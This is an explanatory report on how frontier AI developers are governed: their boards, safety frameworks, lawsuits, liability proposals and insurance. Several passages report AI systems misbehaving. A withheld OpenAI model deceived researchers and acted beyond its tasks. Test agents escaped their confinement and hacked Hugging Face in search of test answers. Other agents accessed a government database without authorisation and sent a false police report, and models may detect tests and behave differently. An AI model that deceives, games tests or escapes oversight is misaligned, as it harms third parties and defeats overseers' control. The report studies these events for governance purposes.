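Fried and Reiter also report that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value and that its chief executive resigned. It is hard to know how much the Ben & Jerry's dispute contributed to either, because investors also reacted badly to Unilever's failed £50 billion bid for a consumer health business in January 2022, and the share price fell sharply.

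Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly destroyed the investors' stakes, lost their positions, and may have left the company less safe. Some later departures support the last claim. Sutskever left in 2024, as did Jan Leike, another leader of OpenAI's safety research, who complained publicly that safety had taken second place to new products. Fried and Reiter also count Mira Murati among the most safety-oriented people who left. She is a less convincing example, because she was the chief technology officer and had overseen the launch of many of those products.

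The damage to investors proved temporary. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it restructured, nearly six times its valuation in the share sale that the crisis had interrupted. Investors have since paid Anthropic and its selling shareholders almost $120 billion for shares with little or no say over the board. They evidently think the guardians are unlikely to ruin them, though they may just expect the guardians never to act.

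Both criticisms can be true of the same board, although they seem opposed and draw on the same five days. OpenAI's directors had few ways to influence safety in ordinary times, and they eventually used one of the most drastic powers a board has. Removing a popular chief executive threatened every employee's job and savings at once. Delaying one model would have threatened much less, and the safety committee can now do that. Fried and Reiter think the 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the risk of another meltdown because the foundation still has all its powers. Their view underrates this milder option, although a long delay would also make staff and suppliers restless.

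Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design because trustees who know that investors can dismiss them will be less inclined to overreach. But investors could dismiss them for a costly decision that is right as well as for a rash one. Trustees who expect to lose their positions for blocking a profitable model may let it through even if it is dangerous.

The second mistake is more serious when a technology could cause a catastrophe. Investors in these companies chose to accept the guardians, could read about them in advance and can lose only what they invested, while the people a dangerous model might harm never made such a choice. Ben & Jerry's is a poor guide to this trade-off because nobody outside the company faced a disaster if its directors did nothing.

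### Who could enforce caution in court?

If the guardians fail to act, shareholders might sue the directors for breach of the oversight duty. After the Blue Bell ruling, a court could well treat AI safety as the central risk of a frontier AI developer. But shareholders would find it hard to claim that either company's directors had no system for hearing about safety problems. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell, and OpenAI's foundation has the committee led by Kolter.

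The remaining claim is that directors consciously ignored warnings. A committee that read the test results, discussed them and made a terrible decision in good faith would not have breached the duty. Evidence would also be harder to get than in Boeing's case, where shareholders quoted directors' emails, because in 2025 Delaware limited shareholders' right to inspect company documents mainly to formal records such as minutes.

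Delaware judges are also more willing to apply the duty when a company has broken the law than when it has taken a bad risk. Partly for this reason, a Delaware court in 2009 dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over the bank's losses on subprime mortgages. Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under detailed safety regulations, whereas AI developers have fewer binding rules to follow. The duty would constrain their directors more if governments passed more such rules.

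As at Boeing, any damages would cover only the company's losses. If a release injured many people but made the company richer, shareholders might have nothing to claim.

Shareholders could also sue over a failure to balance profit against the public benefit, and Anthropic's share offering made that far easier. Before the offering, they needed 2 percent of the shares, worth about $19 billion at the $965 billion valuation Anthropic reached in May 2026. Now they need only $2 million worth, or roughly 24,000 shares at the offer price, because a lower threshold applies to listed companies. A small group of worried investors, or one wealthy person, could hold enough shares to sue.

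Shareholders who sued would still probably lose. Under the Delaware Code, directors satisfy the balancing duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. Owning shares is not by itself a conflict. Directors who meet the first two conditions but get the balance wrong generally don't owe damages, so shareholders could realistically hope for a court order at most. Investors can also use the same right to sue directors for being too cautious. OpenAI's directors have a good defense on safety matters, where they must ignore investors' financial interests, but Anthropic's directors have to weigh those interests.

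The public has no right to enforce Anthropic's Trust either. When Anthropic set it up, the trust agreement gave that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who had owned enough shares for long enough.

A charity controls OpenAI, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware can sue to make the charity's directors keep to its purpose. They could also try to enforce the terms they agreed in 2025, including the rule that safety decisions must disregard profit. They would not need to own shares or wait for the company to lose money. But they would have to find out that the safety committee had ignored a danger, and they have far fewer people who understand AI models than OpenAI does.

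## Safety rules that AI companies write for themselves

AI developers have few binding safety regulations, but many have written their own rules. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and other developers promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve companies had published a framework. Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu, had promised one but not produced it. California and the European Union now impose legal duties relating to these frameworks, but the companies still choose most of what goes into them.

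### The parts of a framework

A framework begins with the capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe. Most companies pick two to four, usually from among chemical and biological weapons, hacking, manipulation of people, and escape from human control. The company tests its models for each capability and sets a threshold, the level at which its existing safeguards would no longer be enough. It promises stronger safeguards for any model that crosses the threshold, and it may promise to stop training or withhold the model until they are ready. The framework should also name the person or committee that makes these decisions.

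Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Testers might give volunteers harmless laboratory problems of similar difficulty, and let some use the model and others only the internet. If the model helps a lot, the company has to add filters that block dangerous requests and guard the model's weights more closely against theft before releasing it.

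All of this depends on judgement. Testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, or the model may detect the test and behave differently. "Significantly" has no agreed meaning. The people who decide usually run the company that wants to sell the model. Boeing's engineers misclassified MCAS, but they used failure categories that the regulator had set, whereas AI companies set their own.

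### Anthropic's policy, from test to release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. Another covers models with enough access and skill to sabotage important work, such as the training of their own successors. The last covers models that automate research, though Anthropic currently tests only for the automation of AI research.

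Anthropic has rewritten the research threshold several times because it is hard to define. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automation, would also count. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, a ninefold gain. At double the pace, they would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

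In July Anthropic added that a steady pace of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. That makes sense if the worry is runaway acceleration. It also means AI could do a large share of the research without crossing the threshold.

When Anthropic has a new model that might be dangerous, the decision goes through these steps:

1. The company's specialists test the model and write up the risks. Anthropic publishes a full Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in between.
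2. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the full report, and outside experts usually comment too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.
4. They send their decision, the report and their colleagues' criticisms to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The board and the trustees normally hear about a decision after the executives have made it. But both must approve the report if Anthropic thinks the risk from AI across the industry is high and its case for going ahead depends heavily on its own models adding little to that risk. This gives the trustees a say that they don't get from their power to elect directors, although the board only has to consult them before changing the policy.

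Outside review is required only if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out so much that an independent researcher could not judge the risk. The trustees can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trustees approve the choice of reviewer. But reviewers cannot block the model, and it may already be in use when they publish, because they get the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment.

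Anthropic promises to delay a model that has crossed the research threshold in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for its safety. Amodei has written that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have the clear lead that the first situation requires. A single careless competitor rules out the second. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in a close race with at least one careless company, which seems the most likely case.

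### How outsiders score the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues did their scoring at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, how it measures them, how it reduces them and who is responsible. A company scores between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion, and a firm promise earns more than a phrase such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

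Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8.

The companies did best at explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, where ten of the twelve got at least half marks. They did much worse at establishing who could challenge that decision. Seven scored nothing for internal audit, and eight scored nothing for having an executive responsible for risk. Nine had no process for finding dangers not already on their lists. All twelve scored below 25 percent for stating how much risk they would accept in terms an outsider could check. Aviation regulators, by contrast, set a numerical limit on catastrophic failures.

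A company that combined the best provision from every framework would score 54 percent, three times the median. This is relevant to the "Race to the Top", an argument that Anthropic's chief executive makes for companies like his in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In his account, a careful company attracts good staff and its rivals copy its practices to compete for them. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. Other developers copied the idea of a framework within months. They have been much slower to copy one another's best provisions, which suggests the effect is real but weaker than he hopes.

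The scores measure companies' written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than its framework says. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without the account of test results it had promised in its framework. A company also earns credit for having a threshold, even if the threshold is too high to be useful. SaferAI based the scoring on its own earlier proposal for good practice, and it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this help and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check the scores. Anthropic's scores are for the May 2025 version of its policy, which it has since replaced.

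The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, rates nine companies on 37 indicators, which cover safety frameworks and much else, including safety research, transparency and current harms. Seven reviewers read the evidence and graded each company from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic got a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a C- for existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

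The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, so it is not a neutral examiner. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its reviewers include Stuart Russell and David Krueger, computer scientists who have long warned of catastrophe, and Sneha Revanur, who runs a group that lobbies for AI regulation. The reviewers chose their own weightings and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they disagreed. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because those companies' customers add the safety controls.

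These objections are strongest against the failing grades and the overall severity of the grading. They are weaker against the ranking of the top two companies, because SaferAI used a quite different method and also put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Neither group could watch people at work, as INPO's inspectors do at nuclear plants.

### Promises to pause

A pause is the most expensive commitment a company can make in its safety framework, and the one companies have most clearly backed away from. The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold.

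Anthropic's first policy effectively required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Later versions loosened other parts of the policy. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced a fixed set of tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from the thresholds, and extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level of danger before reaching the level below. In February 2026, version 3.0 removed the promise to pause even if competitors did not.

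Anthropic says it withdrew the promise because pausing alone could make things worse. If a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument is serious, and it is close to Tallarita's reason for thinking that only governments can do the job. But by its own account, Anthropic withdrew the promise before the situation it fears had arisen.

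People disagree about how firm the promise had been. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone at Anthropic in a personal capacity, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions allowed it to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment. One critic, replying on the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regrets the change but credits Anthropic with making it openly rather than quietly just before a release.

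Other companies have made their rules depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, barred it from developing a model further if the risk remained critical after safeguards. A revision in April 2025 let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection, as long as OpenAI announced the change and stayed more protective than the rival. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. The previous version had no such provision, according to Stelling and colleagues. Google DeepMind's chief executive has suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta's model could fall below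 the threshold if a rival's model was equally dangerous.

Each of these conditions is understandable for one company, but together they create a loop in which one developer relaxes its rules because of another, which can then relax its own in response.

Vaguer wording has a similar effect. Google DeepMind used to define one threshold as roughly doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress, and now refers to "substantially accelerating" progress without a number. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes may reflect what the companies learned. But neither company explained its changes, as Anthropic did at length for its own.

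### Models that companies held back

Companies that weaken their written promises may still act carefully, and in 2026 both leading American developers held models back. In April, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so its thresholds did not require this restriction.

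In September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, however, the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

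This decision is better evidence of restraint than any framework, since OpenAI gave up a product that it had planned to sell within weeks. The sacrifice was limited, though. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that same month, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. A company that decides not to release a model may also still use it internally. In July, the Future of Life Institute had recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely.

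*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks so that it had time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei, the CEO, said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on more capable ones.

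Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up. Lifland expects it to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026). They used the same forecasting model as Lifland, so their result is not independent confirmation.

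However, the six-week delay was not mainly meant to slow AI progress. If Anthropic's engineers use the time to make the weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. Outsiders will need to know what improved during those weeks, which matters more than the number of days.

### Noticing trouble and reporting it

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic took harmful actions that nobody had authorised. Both companies responded by pausing some of their training, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the incidents at Anthropic became public in late July, but the company revealed its pause only about a month later.

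Outsiders had a good chance of hearing about these incidents. One of Anthropic's happened during a test for the UK's AI Security Institute, and OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An incident that stayed within a developer's own systems might have no outside witness. Anthropic's policy requires the company to tell its board about a confirmed breach of the policy that poses a serious safety risk, but telling the public is optional.

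Both companies have since improved their monitoring. OpenAI's new tools are meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Activity that the tools fail to detect could still go on for much longer. Anthropic's system blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

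If monitoring fails, a company depends on employees who are willing to raise the alarm. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

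Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing what the researchers shared. A company has good reasons to protect sensitive information, and an employee who mishandles it may deserve to be fired even if they did it for safety reasons. But the dismissals could deter other staff from speaking up whichever account is right. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the case had already discouraged open disagreement. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI's framework 25 percent on encouraging staff to speak up, because it mentioned a whistleblower policy but included no promise to protect people from retaliation. Anthropic's framework included that promise and scored 90 percent.

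Many employees have expressed doubts in less risky ways. In July, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Amodei signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, so signing took less courage than objecting to a particular release.

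Axios (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and staff had found them hard to control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. "Many" could mean dozens of people or thousands, so the report is weak evidence of what most staff think. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

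## Suing and insuring AI developers

People harmed by an AI model can hold its developer to account by suing, without needing a seat on its board. By late 2026 many had sued, mostly over conversations with chatbots. Each of these cases involves a few victims at most, and the largest developers can afford to pay, so the cases test liability under the conditions where it works best.

### Suits over harm to users

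In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let Garcia claim that the app was a defective product. Such claims help victims because a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was careful. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this suit and several others on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

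Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility and said he had broken its terms of use.

Many more suits followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 new complaints against the company in two days of October, eight of them from state attorneys general. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. California has combined many of the private suits into one proceeding. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), families were still waiting at the start of December to learn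 whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

Both companies changed their products before any verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats in November 2025. Federal regulators had also opened an inquiry into chatbots, and both families had testified in the Senate, so the suits were not the only pressure. Even so, this is roughly how liability is supposed to work for products like heaters. The harm was visible, victims could identify the product, and the companies could change it.

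### When the model acts on its own

The states suing OpenAI mostly accuse it of misleading parents about safety, but they also mention AI agents that act against their users' intentions. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents.

The best-known incident is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with their safeguards switched off. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report, says the models found an unknown flaw in the software confining them, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face in search of the test answers. They did not touch customer data. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed to either request when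 CSIS wrote.

Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI to rely on, and laws against hacking generally require that somebody intended the intrusion. Since January 2026, companies that develop or use AI cannot defend themselves in California by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but a victim may still have to prove negligence.

In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that none of the companies can reliably control its models. Among other incidents, it cites an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

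The nonprofits want a court order rather than damages. An order could come before a catastrophe, so it would not matter how much the companies could pay afterwards. But private plaintiffs under this law normally have to show that they lost money or property themselves. If the nonprofits succeed, a judge will have to decide which AI development is safe enough to continue, as a licensing agency would, but without the agency's engineers.

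### Charging small accidents for large risks

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Weil therefore proposes that courts collect money before such a disaster. When a developer causes a small accident that could have been far worse, the court should add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk.

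A simplified version of the calculation is:

punitive damages per accident = e × U ÷ n

Here U is the expected harm each year for which no court could collect damages, and n is the expected number of small accidents each year from the same weakness. e measures how much the precautions that prevent the small accidents also reduce the large risk. It is 1 if they reduce both in equal proportion and 0 if they don't reduce the large risk.

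The $10 billion company with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion loss could pay victims at most $10 billion. The other $990 billion would go unpaid, so U is $990 million a year. If the same weakness causes a $5 million accident once every five years on average, n is 0.2. With e equal to 1, each small accident would then cost the company $4.95 billion in punitive damages as well as the $5 million. The company would expect to pay about $1 billion a year in total, which matches the harm it expects to cause. A $100 million precaution that halved both risks would save it about $500 million a year, so the company would buy it.

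Weil would also make developers strictly liable. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares them to people who use dynamite or keep a tiger, whom the law already holds strictly liable. By the time of a Harvard talk in February 2026, the framework also included compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

### Objections to Weil's proposal

American law would have to change. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that current law requires proof of negligence and greatly restricts punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 990 times the compensation. But in 1993 the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. That reasoning supports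 Weil's argument, though judges would probably still want a statute before they approved an award as large as the one in the example.

The size of the risk would also be hard to prove. If the jury believed the yearly chance of catastrophe was 0.001 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the award would fall from $4.95 billion to $49.5 million. Experts on flu laboratories disagreed about the risk by far more than a factor of 100.

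Other legal scholars, including Ketan Ramakrishnan, see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation is in place. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. Liability also lets developers, who know their models better than a regulator does, work out which precautions are worthwhile. However, a court must quantify the risk to award these damages, while a regulator can require an obvious precaution without doing so.

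A developer might also prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe any less likely. Weil acknowledges that liability could create "strong incentives to eliminate warning shots", and the factor e addresses this. Better age checks on a chatbot might prevent suicides but would not stop a model escaping, so e would be close to zero and the families' suits would bring no extra damages for that risk. In the Hugging Face case e might be high, because stronger confinement would prevent both small and large escapes. The factor removes the bad incentive, but it also means that developers pay nothing for catastrophic risks that have no related small accidents.

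Small accidents may also be too rare. If the accident in the example happened once every 20 years, the award would have to be $19.8 billion, which the company could not pay without insurance. This objection has become weaker for AI agents. According to CSIS, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. The objection remains strong for engineered pathogens, where the first serious accident could be the catastrophe.

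The proposal also gives developers a reason to hide near misses. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because reporting usually spares them a penalty, while a developer that admitted a small escape could owe billions in damages. Weil's proposal would need to be combined with compulsory incident reporting and heavy penalties for concealment.

### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance depends on insurers being willing to sell it, and most are becoming less willing. CSIS cites a news report that American state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies. One insurer's proposed wording would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG has permission to exclude AI but says it has no current plans to, so less cover has disappeared so far than the approvals suggest. Specialist insurers do sell AI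 policies, with limits of about $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Insurers have good reasons to hesitate to cover AI. They can't easily see how a customer uses it, and past losses vary too widely to help much in setting a price. An error by Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline C$812, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit.

AI developers have little insurance for their size. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks in 2025. Semafor reported that Anthropic planned to pay some of its copyright settlement from its own funds. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without a limit.

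Anthropic told investors that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). In a later draft of the prospectus, it warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe (Irreplaceable Education Fund). The filing also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

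Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions, so these warnings are weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. The point about insurance is more credible because the broker Aon has also said that insurers lack the capacity to cover frontier developers.

Developers pass some of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap most of its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that paid $50,000 in that period and lost $5 million could usually recover no more than $50,000. These terms don't bind outsiders like Hugging Face.

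The shortage of insurance restrains companies that use AI more than those that build it. CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That is plausible for a small company whose clients demand proof of insurance, but the frontier developers have kept building larger models with cover for only a fraction of the claims against them.

### Adapting nuclear insurance

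Cristian Trout proposed in 2024 that developers be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer would face all the victims' claims and have to carry insurance, as reactor owners do under the Price-Anderson Act. Trout expects the insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers have done.

Insurance against hacking has a less encouraging record. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that those insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to make customers improve their security. A nuclear insurer has more reason to inspect because it covers few sites and could lose a lot at any of them. There are also few frontier developers, so Trout's comparison is reasonable.

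Some losses would be too large for any private insurer. Trout proposes that the government insure these losses and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. The fees would help fund safety research. Like the premium for full insurance, the fee would fall when a developer reduced its risk. Owners under Price-Anderson, by contrast, pay nothing for damage above their cap.

The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers' own. Each would estimate the risk and predict what the others would answer. Experts would earn more for an answer that was more common than the group had predicted. People who sincerely hold a view tend to expect more agreement with it than other people do, so experts would usually earn the most by answering honestly. But the method can only reveal what experts believe, so the fee will be wrong if they all misjudge the risk.

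CSIS supports a federal backstop for the largest losses but thinks the nuclear model would need major changes. The United States has about a hundred reactors at known sites, while businesses have built AI models into millions of processes, so it would be harder to decide which AI losses came from the same failure. This problem is serious when a defect spreads among a model's customers, but less so when a model is stolen or escapes, because that would begin at one of a few developers.

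### Written records as proof of care

Insurers would find it easier to cover developers if they could see how the developers manage risk. Kierans and colleagues want developers to record the dangers they find, the trade-offs they make and their reasons. They cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers which found that thorough records of this kind can reduce a nuclear company's liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. The same records would help victims show what a developer knew.

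Kierans and colleagues would also extend to AI a principle from nuclear law, under which operators are liable for harm that other people cause if the operator's security was inadequate. A developer that guarded its model poorly would be liable for harm a thief caused with it. For enforcement, they suggest that a federal body certify developers' practices and that certified developers be rewarded with a cap on their liability.

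A careful developer has much to gain from this arrangement, but a careless one may prefer to write less down, especially after seeing how heavily shareholders relied on the Boeing directors' emails. The cap would have to be low to attract careless developers, and the lower it was, the less they would pay for a catastrophe.

### Does a trillion-dollar company have enough to lose?

The Associated Press put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026. That is more than the $1 trillion loss in the example, but most of it reflects expected future profits, which might disappear if a disaster led governments to ban the company's models. Victims would then have to rely mainly on the company's cash, roughly $250 billion after the share offering, and suppliers would claim some of that too.

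Shareholders could lose more than victims could collect. They would lose the $1.75 trillion whether it went to victims or vanished, so they have a strong reason to want the company to be careful even if no damages are paid. But as at Three Mile Island, their loss does not grow with the harm. If the disaster cost $10 trillion, halving a 0.1 percent yearly risk would be worth $5 billion a year to the public but only $875 million to the shareholders.

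A larger developer should be more willing to pay for a safeguard with a fixed price, such as better security, but no more willing to accept a delay, because the cost of a delay grows with the company. If a delay halved that risk for a year but let rivals take 1 percent of Anthropic's future business, shareholders would lose $17.5 billion to avoid an expected loss a twentieth as large, $875 million. The ratio would be the same for a company worth $10 billion, whose shareholders would lose $100 million to avoid an expected loss of $5 million.

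### Bills on liability

One bill in Congress would expand AI developers' liability, and another would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and restrict contract terms that limit developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their models, if the developers published technical details. Neither bill would require insurance. According to CSIS, efforts to settle AI liability through legislation have stalled or been withdrawn in both the United States and the European Union.

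A 2025 Rhode Island bill came closer to Weil's ideas. It would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the model, but it did not pass that year.

The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and formally withdrew it in July 2025. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software, including AI, and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Victims will not have to prove negligence, but they can claim only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to personal property and lost data. A business that loses money because its AI model fails will still have to rely on its contract or on national law.

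## The White House Accord: internal controls, auditors and board committees for AI

Six American technology companies have agreed to supervise AI much as listed companies supervise their accounts. Their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Despite its name, the accord covers AI in general. Trump ordered the government the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

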